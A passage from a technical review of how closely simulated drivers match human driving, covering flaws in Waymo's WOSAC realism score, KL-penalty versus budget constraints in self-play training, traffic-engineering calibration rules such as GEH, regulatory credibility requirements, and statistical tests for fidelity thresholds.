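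Zhang and colleagues conclude that WOMD contains too few short headways and sharp decelerations. However, the braking and lane-change comparisons concern robotaxis, not human drivers. WOMD's recordings date from before 2021, and the robotaxi software had changed by 2023. The cities and recording methods also differ, and the team does not claim to separate these causes. The clearest difference was in Phoenix, where the robotaxis moved off about two seconds after the human driver ahead, sooner than any Waymo car in WOMD. Newer software could explain this.

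So only the headways provide evidence about human drivers, and that evidence is mixed. The robotaxi results matter more for reference policies trained only on the recording car's driving, because those policies may partly imitate software that Waymo no longer uses.

### Adding collisions to a perfect copy

Cornelisse tested how the WOSAC score responds to known changes in behaviour, using PufferDrive's reimplementation of it. Some tests used scenes without recorded collisions or off-road events, and one used 5,000 random training scenes with their errors left in. Scores from the two sets are not comparable.

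| Scenes | Simulated behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Exact copy of the log | 0.820 |
| Cleaned | Copy with collisions throughout one rollout | almost unchanged |
| Cleaned | Copy with one collision in every rollout | 0.57 |
| Cleaned | Random policy | 0.454 |
| Uncleaned | Copy with all collisions and off-road events removed | 0.72 |

The copy of the recorded driving scores below 1 because the score ignores timing. The random policy scores 0.454, so the part of the scale below that is effectively unused. A policy can earn part of the score just because an event absent from the log, such as a collision, is also absent from some of its rollouts.

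Collisions carry 25% of the weight in the score, and a rollout with many collisions counts the same as a rollout with one. Adding a collision to all 32 rollouts cuts the likelihood of the recorded outcome, no collision, from 1 to almost 0. The score loses 0.25 and drops to 0.57, more than two thirds of the way to the random policy's score. Adding collisions at every step of a single rollout leaves the other 31 free of them, so the likelihood is 0.97 and the score loses only about 0.008.

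The benchmark estimates how often something happens across possible futures, so it is reasonable to score a car that collides once in a future the same as one that collides ten times. A simulator that crashes in every future is much less realistic than one that crashes in one future out of 32, however long that single crash lasts. Cornelisse objects that colliding once is very different from colliding ten times, but the stronger objection is that the score ignores severity. It penalizes a scrape at walking pace as much as a crash at 50 km/h.

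A yes-or-no collision feature treats all collisions alike, so it can miss large differences in severity. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the change in speed at impact in collisions that their policy caused. The change exceeded 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, in 23.3% of these collisions for self-play without human data and 2.0% for self-play with human data.

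### Copying humans without their recorded errors

For the uncleaned scenes, Cornelisse built a policy that reproduces the log exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard at the time, even though it had access to the entire recorded future and the real entries had only one second of history.

The loss comes from scenes where the log contains a collision or an off-road event but none of the 32 rollouts does, so the likelihood of the recorded outcome is close to zero. If the score averaged likelihoods directly over road users, the error rates of 4.2% and 16.3% would lower it by about 0.25 × (0.042 + 0.163), or 0.05. Averaging logarithms lowers it more, because one near-zero likelihood reduces the result for the whole scene. With one false collision among eight road users, the collision likelihood is at most 0.48, compared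 with about 0.88 under direct averaging.

The policy is somewhat artificial because Cornelisse set the collision and off-road indicators to zero without moving any vehicles. The boxes still overlap, and the distances between them still match the log. A real policy that kept vehicles apart would lose slightly more of the realism score. The leaderboard position is also approximate, since it is based on comparing scores from training scenes in PufferDrive with scores from test scenes on Waymo's server.

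*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* found the same effect with trained models. In one validation scene, noise in the data makes the recorded vehicle appear to hit the road boundary. The original model had an off-road rate of 6.7% in this scene, and a version trained further with reinforcement learning had a rate of 0.5%. The safer version still got a lower realism score, 0.550 compared with 0.700. Its off-road likelihood was 0.176, while the original's was 0.771. This likelihood has a weight of 25% in the score, so it accounts for the whole difference.

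Despite the penalty, safer driving can raise the score. In the same work, choosing among many candidate movements and rejecting unsafe ones reduced the off-road rate from 15.3% to 5.2%, and the score rose from 0.724 to 0.758. Most logged vehicles stay on the road, so staying on the road usually raises the score.

Safety training can lower a score for reasons other than label noise. Two simpler forms of reinforcement learning also reduced collisions and off-road events, but their scores fell to 0.694 and 0.703. The team attributes this to rollouts becoming too similar. The displacement errors for one of the two methods support that explanation, because the mean error hardly changed while the error of the closest rollout rose from 1.32 to 2.12 metres.

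Label errors matter most near the top of the leaderboard, where entries differ by a few thousandths. They also matter for models that train on the score, such as Ahmadi and colleagues' RLFTSim, because these models are then trained to imitate false collisions in the log. Cornelisse argues that beyond some point a higher score only reflects labelling noise. Nobody has located that point, but rescoring the leading entries on cleaned scenes would show whether their ranking changes.

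Cornelisse is mainly interested in policies that drive towards a known destination, whereas Montali and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, want simulators to match real driving, including distracted drivers, close calls and crashes. They think a simulator that removes every collision leaves out rare events that belong in the distribution, and that a poor automated driver should sometimes crash in realistic traffic. This is a sound principle for test traffic, but they acknowledge that WOMD has few examples of such events. Since nearly all its recorded collisions are false, the collision feature cannot reward a simulator for crashing as people do.

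Montali and colleagues gave collisions and leaving the road extra weight to promote safety. This works when a scene's labels are correct, but when they record a collision that didn't happen, the extra weight increases the penalty for driving safely.

### A legal path with a low map score

*SPACeR* describes a scene in which the recorded driver turns into a parking lot while the simulated car continues straight along the road. The simulated car gets a low map score even though it stays on the road and never touches the kerb. The paper concludes that WOSAC measures similarity to the logs, which is not the same as safety or human-likeness.

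One scene cannot show that the scoring is unfair. If some drivers on that road turn into the parking lot, a realistic simulator should sometimes turn too. A simulator that never turns should lose points when the recorded driver turned, but over many scenes it would regain those points when the driver went straight. Waymo acknowledges on its *Sim Agents* page that it cannot directly compare the distributions of simulated and real futures, because each history has only one recorded future.

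The size of the penalty in this example is troubling. Choosing a different destination should somewhat lower the simulated car's score on speed and distance to the road edge, which have small weights. But if the map does not include the parking lot, the log also contains an off-road event, and the simulated car loses most of the credit for a feature worth 25% of the score because it stayed on the road.

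The same features suit pedestrians poorly, because pedestrians are supposed to be off the road most of the time. *SPACeR* notes that the benchmark does not measure whether pedestrians keep to pavements or use crossings.

### Points for running into pedestrians

Waymo's related Scenario Generation Challenge is an even clearer example of rewarded errors. Entrants receive a map, one second of the recording car's movement and the number of road users of each type. They must place all the road users in the scene and simulate them. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation*, the score pools each feature over everyone in the scene, instead of giving each road user a separate histogram, because generated road users have no recorded counterparts.

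*SHRED*, by Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a simple competition entry based mainly on hand-written rules. The team noticed that recorded collisions become more common as the number of pedestrians rises. This happens because pedestrians walk close together and get in and out of cars, so their bounding boxes overlap, and because the labelling software sometimes detects a pedestrian inside a vehicle. The team added a rule that forces every second pedestrian into a collision in scenes with more than four pedestrians. The score rose from 0.616 to 0.624, enough for third place.

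An exact copy of the log scored 0.692 on the team's validation sample. Its off-road likelihood was only 0.625 because of pooling. If 40% of the objects in a scene are off the road, roughly the average in the data, even an exact copy gets a likelihood of 0.4 for each off-road object and 0.6 for each of the others. The geometric mean across all objects is then 0.51.

The team also tried using distributions averaged over all scenes as the prediction for every scene. This method ignores the map and the traffic, yet it scored 0.633, which is higher than SHRED's score and 91% of the copy's. A high score on this metric is therefore weak evidence that a model's predictions reflect the specific scene.

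These numbers do not apply to WOSAC, which uses cleaner tracks and scores only selected road users, each individually. But the forced collisions show that a team can find a pattern in the labelling errors and gain from it. A neural network trained on the same logs could learn such a pattern without anyone noticing.

### Proposed repairs

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not running formal challenges in 2026, although the leaderboards still accept entries. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* reported that the organisers intended to revise the scoring for 2025, but neither change Waymo lists for that year removes false collisions or off-road events. In the meantime, researchers can compute other measures themselves.

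**Separating safety from realism.** Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and off-road events in ordinary driving as hard constraints and using the realism score only for other behavior. Cornelisse and colleagues already report collisions, their severity and the realism score separately. Wang and colleagues likewise report rates of collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for all moving road users, not just those the benchmark selects.

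Separate reporting has few drawbacks and lets readers see whether a low score comes from crashes or from unusual driving. A hard limit of zero collisions suits a policy that will drive a car, but it would remove from test traffic the bad drivers that Montali and colleagues want to keep. A better target for test traffic is a crash rate taken from police or insurance records, since WOMD is far too small to supply one.

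Scoring only error-free scenes would also remove the false events, but it would change the sample. If errors were independent, only about a third of scenes with five scored road users would be error-free. Errors probably cluster, so more scenes than that would remain, but the excluded scenes would tend to be those with parking lots, narrow streets and crowds.

Cornelisse wants the score to reflect when a vehicle acts as well as what it does. Montali and colleagues deliberately left timing out to allow simulators some flexibility. That flexibility is reasonable for a car that starts moving half a second late, but not for one that yields only after the other car has passed.

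Separate histograms for every tenth of a second would be too strict, and they would be unreliable because each would have only 32 simulated values spread over 20 bins. One-second windows would contain 320 values each and allow for small delays. For interactions, it may be better to measure timing relative to the other road user, for instance by which car enters the junction first and how long the second one waits.

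**Smoothing the densities.** A histogram treats values on either side of a bin edge as completely different, however close they are. Suppose one bin covers distances to the nearest object of two to four metres, and all the simulated distances fall in it. A recorded distance of 3.99 metres then has a likelihood of nearly 1, and one of 4.01 metres has a likelihood of nearly 0. Cornelisse found such jumps in the real data.

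A kernel density estimate, which spreads each simulated value over its neighbours, would remove the jumps. Waymo mentions it as an alternative to histograms in its description of the metric. Someone would have to choose the width of the spread, and too wide a spread would hide real differences. Smoothing also wouldn't help with collisions and leaving the road, which have no neighbouring values, so the largest source of error would remain.

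Cornelisse also suggests dividing each score by a log copy's score on the same scenes, which would make results from different sets easier to compare. But the random policy would still get 0.55 on the cleaned scenes. Subtracting the random policy's score from both scores before dividing would give the random policy 0 and the log copy 1.

Cornelisse's most ambitious proposal is to measure how policies coordinate with people: whether they yield, which gaps they take and how they negotiate. This comes closest to the purpose of fidelity, and it doesn't depend on one recorded future, because researchers can pool many similar encounters and compare acceptance rates. A false bounding box in one frame would also affect an acceptance curve built from hundreds of turns less than it would affect a yes-or-no collision feature.

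Cornelisse does not specify such a test, and WOMD would be poorly suited to it. Drivers tend to become more willing to take a given gap the longer they wait, but a WOMD scene lasts only nine seconds, which is often too short to show how long a driver has waited. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models fitted to its smoothed tracks tend to underestimate how much drivers vary in the gaps they accept. Recordings from fixed cameras or drones above a junction would show the whole wait, including every gap the driver refused.

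## What thresholds for fidelity are in use?

A fidelity threshold is the largest divergence from human behaviour accepted for a stated purpose. Traffic engineers have used numerical limits for decades, mostly for vehicle counts and journey times. Researchers who train driving policies rarely set a threshold. They report which policy comes closest to human drivers, leaving readers to guess whether the remaining divergence is acceptable.

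### Benchmarks without a pass mark

Waymo ranks entries to its sim agents challenge by realism score and sets no minimum score. Recent papers also compare their results with those of other models. Ahmadi and colleagues present theirs as the best realism score to date, and the *SPACeR* team calls its policy competitive with imitation models. The nearest thing to a pass mark is the 0.77 that Pei and colleagues subtract from the realism score when they use it as a reward, so higher scores are rewarded and lower ones penalised. Leading models already score about 0.78, so the figure reflects current performance and has no obvious link to what a safety test would need.

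Engineers who build such tests are no more specific. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) describes surrounding traffic that is "as naturalistic as necessary", which is a sensible principle but sets no threshold.

One obstacle to a common threshold is that the field has no agreed working definition of realistic simulation, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. Researchers have different aims, and each would need its own threshold. Some want traffic with the right statistics, some want plausible reactions to anything the tested car might do, and others want to reproduce the driving logs or the mental processes that produce human driving.

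Without an outside standard, it can be unclear whether a result indicates higher or lower fidelity. *SPACeR* scored 38 motion planners (programs that choose an automated car's path) in three kinds of traffic: replayed logs, CAT-K's simulated drivers and its own simulated drivers. The planners' scores in log replay correlated less with their scores among *SPACeR*'s drivers than with their scores among CAT-K's. *SPACeR* takes the lower correlation as a sign that its traffic is more reactive and so more realistic. That may be right, since replayed drivers don't react at all, but erratic traffic would also lower the correlation.

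### A penalty weight sets a price

Self-play methods that use human data contain an indirect kind of threshold. They train the policy to maximise its reward minus a weight, *λ*, times its divergence from a reference policy. The weight sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify each extra nat of divergence, but it does not cap the total divergence.

Suppose people accept a certain gap half the time, and going is worth 0.05 more reward than waiting. Treat this as a single decision, with forward KL as the divergence and a weight of 0.075. The policy that maximises

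*q*(go) × 0.05 − 0.075 × KL(*p*‖*q*)

goes 65% of the time, at a divergence of 0.05 nats. If going is instead worth 0.20 more than waiting, the same weight produces a policy that goes 85% of the time, at a divergence of 0.33 nats. The price is the same in both cases, but the policy "buys" nearly seven times as much divergence in the second. A policy will therefore depart furthest from human behaviour wherever the reward for doing so is largest, which may be exactly where other drivers least expect it.

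Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.2 for human-regularised PPO. They compared the resulting policies on how often they reached their goals, collided or left the road, and on how closely they matched the human logs, then chose 0.06 as the best overall compromise between performance and resemblance. In spiced self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues held the weight at 0.075 throughout training. Both teams track the KL divergence during training, but neither sets an upper limit on it.

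The two weights aren't directly comparable, although they look similar. Human-regularised PPO multiplies the ordinary training objective by 0.94 and the divergence by 0.06, a ratio of 0.064, while spiced self-play leaves the ordinary objective unscaled. Only spiced self-play subtracts a point from the reward for a collision or for leaving the road. The action sets also differ, so a nat of divergence is not the same quantity in the two methods.

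Spiced self-play also gives the policy the weight as an input. In principle, a developer could train one policy over a range of weights and adjust how human-like it is afterwards. The team didn't do this, but it would make it much easier to measure how behaviour changes with the weight.

*SPACeR* uses two weighted terms, a penalty on reverse KL and a reward for each action in proportion to its log-probability under the reference. The reward favours the most typical action every time, and using it alone made the policy's choices less varied. Two policies trained with the same total weight could therefore resemble humans in quite different ways, depending on how that weight is split between the terms.

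Both Cornelisse papers use a PPO clip range of 0.2, which limits how much a single update can change the policy relative to its previous version. This is not a fidelity threshold, because after thousands of updates the policy can be any distance from human driving.

### A budget sets the size

The alternative is to fix the divergence and let the price adjust. The policy then maximises its reward subject to

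divergence from the reference ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the budget. The usual way to enforce this is with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty weight that changes during training. If the divergence is above the budget, the algorithm raises the multiplier. If it is below, the algorithm lowers the multiplier, and the policy can pursue reward more freely.

With a budget of 0.1 nats, the policy in the example goes 71% of the time whether going is worth 0.05 or 0.20 more than waiting. The multiplier settles at 0.048 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. A fixed weight would also have to change by a factor of four to give the same behaviour.

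*VLM-SAFE* (2025) derives the general form of the solution when the limit applies to reverse KL. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

*p*(*a*) exp[*α* *A*(*a*)]

where *p* is the reference, *A* is the advantage (how much better the action is than the policy's average) and *α* is the inverse of the multiplier. A small budget means a small *α* and a policy close to the reference. For a fixed reward there is always some penalty weight that gives the same policy as a given budget, so the two approaches differ mainly in which number a person chooses and which one the algorithm finds. The formula also shows that if the reference gives an action no probability at all, no amount of reward can bring it back.

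In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a person drove a simulated car by keyboard through an unprotected left turn and a roundabout. For the left turn, the person recorded 40 successful drives in a cautious style and 40 in an aggressive one. Five networks trained on the recordings together formed the reference policy. The team then trained new policies with either a fixed penalty weight of 0.002 or a budget of 0.8 nats of reverse KL from the reference policy.

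The actions in this work follow normal distributions, so a limit of 0.8 nats can be converted roughly into a difference in speed. If the policy and the reference have the same spread and their average target speeds are *d* standard deviations apart, the divergence is *d*²/2, so the limit allows a difference of up to 1.26 standard deviations. The reference's standard deviation was typically a little under 0.2 on the paper's scale, or about 1 metre per second, so the policy could drive up to about 1.3 metres per second faster or slower than the person would. This limit is fairly loose, because an observer who knew both distributions could tell from a single action which one had produced it 74% of the time.

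The team tuned this budget, along with its other settings, for the best training performance. The limit on departing from the human driver therefore reflects what helped the car finish its drives and is not an estimate of how much departure other road users would tolerate.

| Task | Budget of 0.8 nats | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, aggressive style | 92% | 96% |
| Left turn, cautious style | 90% | 96% |
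| Roundabout | 80% | 84% |

These are the shares of 50 test drives that reached the destination in time without colliding or leaving the road. The fixed penalty did better each time, but by only two or three drives, so the results are weak evidence against budgets. The team suggests that the penalty helps in the roundabout because it gives the policy feedback at every step, whereas the task reward comes only at the end.

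*Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (2024) sets a budget on Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. The reference is a language model that receives a written description of the traffic and picks one of five manoeuvres, so the budget limits how far the policy can depart from the language model's choices rather than from human driving. The paper requires the budget to be below 1 and gives the divergence a range of 0 to 1, which is the range with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.69, so a budget of 0.7 would allow any policy.

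Budgets of this kind usually limit an average over many situations. A policy could diverge from the reference by 0.01 nats in each of 99 uneventful moments and by 9 nats in one left turn, and still average only about 0.1. A tight budget also doesn't keep a policy close to human drivers if the reference itself imitates them poorly. *SoftCTRL* (2024) warns that tying a new policy to an imitation policy can make the new one overcautious.

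*Adaptive Autopilot* (2024) reverses this arrangement. It rewards the car for choosing actions like those a model of human driving predicts, and uses the Lagrange multiplier to enforce a safety constraint. It sets no threshold for human-likeness. The car drives as much like a human as it can while meeting the safety constraint, which may be a more natural priority for a car with passengers.

### Limits on simulated traffic flow

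Highway engineers simulate traffic to predict what a new junction or an extra lane would do. Before relying on a model, they adjust it until it reproduces today's traffic, and official guidance tells them how closely. The best-known measure is the GEH statistic, named after the initials of its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers. For a simulated flow *M* and a counted flow *C*, both in vehicles per hour, it is

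GEH = √[2(*M* − *C*)² / (*M* + *C*)]

If the model sends 1,100 vehicles an hour down a road where engineers counted 1,000, GEH is √(20,000/2,100), or about 3.1. The common rule, which appears in the British Department for Transport's *TAG unit M3-1 highway assignment modelling*, is that GEH should be below 5 on at least 85% of the links (stretches of road between junctions) checked. The road in this example would count towards that 85%.

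The GEH statistic is a compromise between absolute and percentage error. An error of 50 vehicles an hour is large on a lane that carries 100 but trivial on a motorway. A 20% error is trivial on that lane, where it amounts to 20 vehicles an hour, but serious on a motorway, where it can amount to hundreds.

| Vehicles counted per hour | Simulated flows with GEH below 5 | Largest excess allowed |
|---|---|---|
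| 100 | 56 to 156 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 849 to 1,164 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 4,653 to 5,359 | 7% |

The GEH statistic depends on how long vehicles are counted. Over fifteen minutes, the same traffic would give 275 simulated vehicles against 250 counted, and a GEH of 1.5 instead of 3.1. Applying the limit of 5 to quarter-hour counts without converting them to hourly rates would make the test much weaker.

A model can pass this rule even if its drivers behave nothing like people. At 1,100 vehicles an hour in one lane, a car passes every 3.3 seconds on average. If the cars are evenly spaced, a driver waiting to turn left across them never gets a six-second gap and stays stuck. If they travel in pairs, with the cars in each pair dangerously close at half a second apart, a gap of about six seconds follows each pair, and half of the Bay Area drivers would accept it. GEH compares only vehicle counts, so it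 is the same in both cases, and it would not detect cars passing through each other.

American guidance has moved away from the rule. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) issued traffic simulation guidelines in 2004 and revised them in 2019. According to a comparison in *13.5.2.4 FHWA Traffic Analysis Toolbox, Volume III (2019) Requirements*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) manual, the 2004 criteria included GEH, hourly flows and travel times. Simulated travel times had to be within 15% of those observed, or within one minute if that was more, so a 20-minute journey could be off by three minutes and a four-minute journey by one. The criteria applied only to the peak hour, and TxDOT's *13.5.2.1 FHWA Traffic Analysis Toolbox, Volume III (2004) Requirements* notes that a model had to match on at least two measures to count as calibrated.

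FHWA (2019) explains that those numbers were examples, which readers mistook for official criteria because the agency had given no clear guidance on calibration. According to Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019), one aim of the revision was to replace all subjective criteria with statistically valid ones derived from observed data. The 2019 version drops GEH and compares the model with "variation envelopes", bands that show how much real traffic varies on similar days. It also requires the model to follow changes over time, such as when a queue forms and clears. The limits therefore differ from road to road, and engineers need far more data to set them.

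Both versions include visual audits, in which an engineer checks whether queues and bottlenecks look right. These audits catch some unrealistic results that a count would miss, but they rely on the engineer's judgement.

Some thresholds in traffic guidance do not measure how closely a simulation resembles real traffic. In ATAP, the Australian guidance, the target for the "normalised gap" is below 1%. This gap compares the total cost of the simulated journeys with their total cost if every driver had the lowest-cost route. A value near zero shows that the calculation has settled, but the simulated traffic can still be entirely wrong.

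Traffic engineers also separate calibration from validation more strictly than most work on learned drivers does. TxDOT's *13.5 Calibration* considers a model calibrated when its statistics are within acceptable ranges, and validated only when it also reproduces data not used to adjust it. By that standard, NeuralNDE's fitted crash rate counts as calibration, and only the results it was not tuned to match come close to validation.

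### Simulation as safety evidence

Regulators have to judge a simulation's fidelity when a manufacturer offers simulated driving as evidence that an automated vehicle is safe. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, manufacturers can use such evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. This approach comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries share.

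The credibility assessment covers five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its code and inputs are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions in question. The manufacturer chooses the accuracy measures and the required level of agreement, and defends both choices to the approval authority. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for how closely simulated drivers must resemble human ones.

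UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, likewise requires manufacturers to demonstrate that a simulation tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests, but it does not specify how strong the correlation must be. When these rules refer to human drivers, they mostly use a careful and competent driver as a safety standard.

There are good reasons not to give a numerical threshold. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, and argue that evidence has to fit the particular claim a test supports. A simulator might be close enough to real driving to show that a car brakes for a queue, but much too crude to show that it can negotiate a left turn.

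But this flexibility means that much depends on the manufacturer's evidence, and published research gives manufacturers limited help. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% of the studies reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 of the 235 used measures from more than one of four families: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. Even in those 61, the range of measures does not establish whether a given discrepancy changes the verdict of a test, which an authority would need to know to set a threshold for the realism of simulated drivers.

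### Can people tell the difference?

A more direct test is to ask people whether a human or a machine is driving, and to accept the machine if they guess no better than chance. This threshold has an obvious meaning and requires no reference policy or choice of features.

*Towards Human-Compatible Autonomous Car* (2022) reports such a test on real roads. Its 69 participants rode in cars driven by either a person or an automated system, then judged which had been driving. The system failed because passengers recognised it more often than chance, whereas their judgements were close to chance when a person drove. The test needs both kinds of ride, because a passenger who always answered "machine" would be right on every automated ride without noticing anything about the driving.

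Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. Suppose 69 people judge one ride each, and the policy fails if they are right significantly more than half the time, at the usual 5% level. At least 42 of them (61%) would have to be right for the policy to fail. If people judge correctly 60% of the time, the policy would still pass about half of such tests. With 20 people it would pass seven times out of eight, so a developer could make passing more likely by recruiting fewer passengers.

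The result also depends on what the judges can perceive. A passenger feels harsh braking and jerky steering but may not notice that the car waits for unusually long gaps in traffic. The driver behind would notice the waiting but can't feel the jerks. A single ride mostly tests whether the car seems human-driven, not whether the policy varies as much as human drivers do.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky consider driving among real people the only true test of whether a policy is compatible with them. As a substitute, they suggest having people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. Researchers could then record whether participants brake, hesitate or misread the car's intentions, as well as ask them to judge its driving. Such a test would still need a threshold, and the natural one is how often people react in the same ways around a human driver.

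## How could a threshold be justified?

A developer could justify a fidelity threshold by citing fixed reference points, differences among human drivers, a statistical test, or what goes wrong when a policy exceeds it.

### Rescaling between two reference points

If the WOSAC realism score is rescaled so that the random policy gets 0 and the logged oracle gets 1, MVTE, the best entry of 2023, gets

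(0.645 − 0.155) / (0.722 − 0.155) = 0.86

The 86% figure depends heavily on the lower reference point, so it does not mean that MVTE is 86% human. The random agent used as that point is far worse than any serious simulator. MVTE gets 0.82 if the constant-velocity agent is used as zero, and 0.48 if zero is the Wayformer entry that repeats one rollout and replans twice a second. The total also doesn't show differences between features. Rescaling the likelihoods that Montali and colleagues report gives MVTE 0.98 for angular acceleration but only 0.62 for linear acceleration.

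On Cornelisse's cleaned scenes, a plainly unacceptable policy can also get 0.86 of the way from the random policy's score of 0.454 to the log copy's 0.820. A collision in every rollout lowers the score by 0.25, so if every car copies its log exactly but crashes in a fifth of its rollouts, the score drops by only about 0.05, to 0.77.

Simple rule-based driving also scores well. Distelzweig and colleagues used the 2024 version of the score, on which random driving got 0.41 and the logs got 0.80. Traffic driven by the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) got 0.67, two thirds of the way from random driving to the logs. SMART got 0.74, which rescales to 0.85. This doesn't show that SMART and MVTE are equally realistic, because the two versions of the score calculate the features differently and the two random policies behave differently.

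The upper reference point has a different problem. The oracle copies the one future that happened, but a perfect model of the human population would often produce a different one. So even a perfect model would score below 1 after rescaling, and nobody knows by how much. Rescaling helps to compare results from the same scenes, but it doesn't make the choice of pass mark any less arbitrary.

### Variation among human drivers

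A more natural standard is to accept a policy if it differs from human drivers no more than they differ from one another. A researcher could split the human data into random halves and calculate the divergence between them, then calculate it between different drivers and between different cities. These comparisons give very different limits.

Drivers differ a great deal from one another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive a simulated motorway up to four times each, with a different share of automated trucks each time. Differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 77% of the variance in the main outcomes. At 60%, the squared difference between two drives by the same person is on average only 40% of that between drives by two different people. The team recruited by emailing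 university students, and most participants were under 30, so drivers in general may vary more.

*A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites earlier work that seems to suggest the opposite, namely that fluctuations in car-following come mainly from inconsistent responses by the same driver. The two findings are compatible, because summarising a long stretch of driving averages out much of a driver's moment-to-moment inconsistency. People also differ in how consistent they are. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) measured the spread of each driver's behaviour and found that most mild drivers varied little, while some others varied much more.

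A range based on how far individual drivers differ from the population is too wide for test traffic. Suppose half of drivers always accept a six-second gap and the other half always refuse it. Each driver then has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the population. A policy that always accepts the gap is within the human range, but traffic made up of its copies would never refuse one. The same range makes more sense for a policy that drives a single car, which only has to resemble one ordinary driver. Even then, the developer has to leave out the worst drivers in the sample, or the policy could pass by driving like them.

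Differences between places are harder to interpret. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (Leungbootnak, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared headways in five datasets using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

| Datasets compared | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|
| highD and exiD, both from German motorways | 0.050 |
| NGSIM and Waymo | 0.197 |
| highD and Waymo | 0.380 |
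| highD and Lyft | 0.748 |

Almost any policy would pass a limit of 0.748, and most of the other datasets would fail a limit of 0.050. The larger values reflect more than differences between people, because the Waymo and Lyft recordings include automated vehicles and cover city streets.

Road type matters even within one collection. *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (2024) found signs of several clusters in drivers' average acceleration at NGSIM's Peachtree and Lankershim sites, but a single peak at its US 101 and I-80 sites. Sensors also matter. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024), critically short times to collision accounted for up to 0.42% of values in Argoverse 2 and mostly around 0% in Lyft and nuPlan, but the datasets also differed greatly in noise.

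Pooled human behaviour can change even when drivers do not change how they drive. As Chen and colleagues raised the share of automated trucks from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that drivers spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers followed trucks and cars as closely as before, but they spent more time behind trucks, where they kept longer gaps. A researcher comparing cities would count such a change as human variation unless they first matched the traffic. Otherwise, a policy could pass because the circumstances differed, even if it did not drive like a person.

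### The sampling floor

Two samples from identical drivers will still differ by chance, and KL divergence counts chance differences in either direction as positive. If a histogram has *K* well-filled bins, with *n* independent samples on one side and *m* on the other, the expected KL divergence between two samples from the same distribution is about

½ (*K* − 1) (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With 50 bins and 500 samples per side, this is ½ × 49 × 0.004, or about 0.10 nats. A threshold of 0.05 nats would therefore reject most perfect policies. With 5,000 samples per side, the floor falls to 0.01 nats. The formula no longer holds if some bins are nearly empty.

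Using two halves of the human data as a baseline can make a policy look closer to human drivers than it is, because smaller samples have a higher floor. Suppose there are 1,000 human samples. The two halves have 500 each, so their measured divergence is about 0.10 nats. If a developer then compares 1,000 samples from a policy with all 1,000 human samples, the floor is only 0.05 nats. The policy could have a true divergence of 0.05 nats and still look as close to the human drivers as they are to each other. Using the same sample sizes in both comparisons avoids this problem.

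The researcher should also keep all of each driver's data in the same half. If moments from the same drive end up in both halves, the halves will be too alike, and the baseline will be too strict.

### Significance tests and equivalence tests

A significance test helps us avoid mistaking chance for a real difference, but failing to find a difference does not show that two distributions are the same. Suppose people accept a six-second gap 50% of the time and a policy accepts it 60% of the time. With 100 turns by each, an ordinary test at the 5% level would miss this difference about 70% of the time.

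The Phoenix comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows how weak the evidence from a passed test can be. With 110 headways between human drivers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic could reach about 0.13 without being significant. With only seven headways for robotaxis behind human drivers and ten for human drivers behind robotaxis, the statistic would have to exceed roughly 0.5 and 0.4 respectively to be significant, even if the other dataset were unlimited.

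Large samples cause the opposite problem. For *n* independent samples a side, the 5% limit of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is about 1.36 √(2/*n*).

| Samples a side | 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |

The difference of 0.050 between the two German datasets would pass the test with 1,000 samples from each and fail with 10,000, although the drivers are the same. Leungbootnak and colleagues had so much data that the p-values for all their pairs were close to zero. A policy that had to pass this test against a large dataset would need to match human driving more closely than German motorway drivers match each other.

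The choice of test also matters. The same team fitted seven formulas to the headways in each of the five datasets. A chi-square test rejected all 35 fits, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test accepted 30, possibly because it compared a few dozen histogram bins instead of every headway. Whether a fit was accepted had little to do with how much it differed from the data. One accepted fit had a KL divergence of 0.31 nats from the data, while one rejected fit had a divergence of 0.003 nats.

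Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that the policy matches human drivers. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and the policy passes only if the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the policy and human drivers may differ by at most five percentage points in how often they accept six-second gaps. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5 points.

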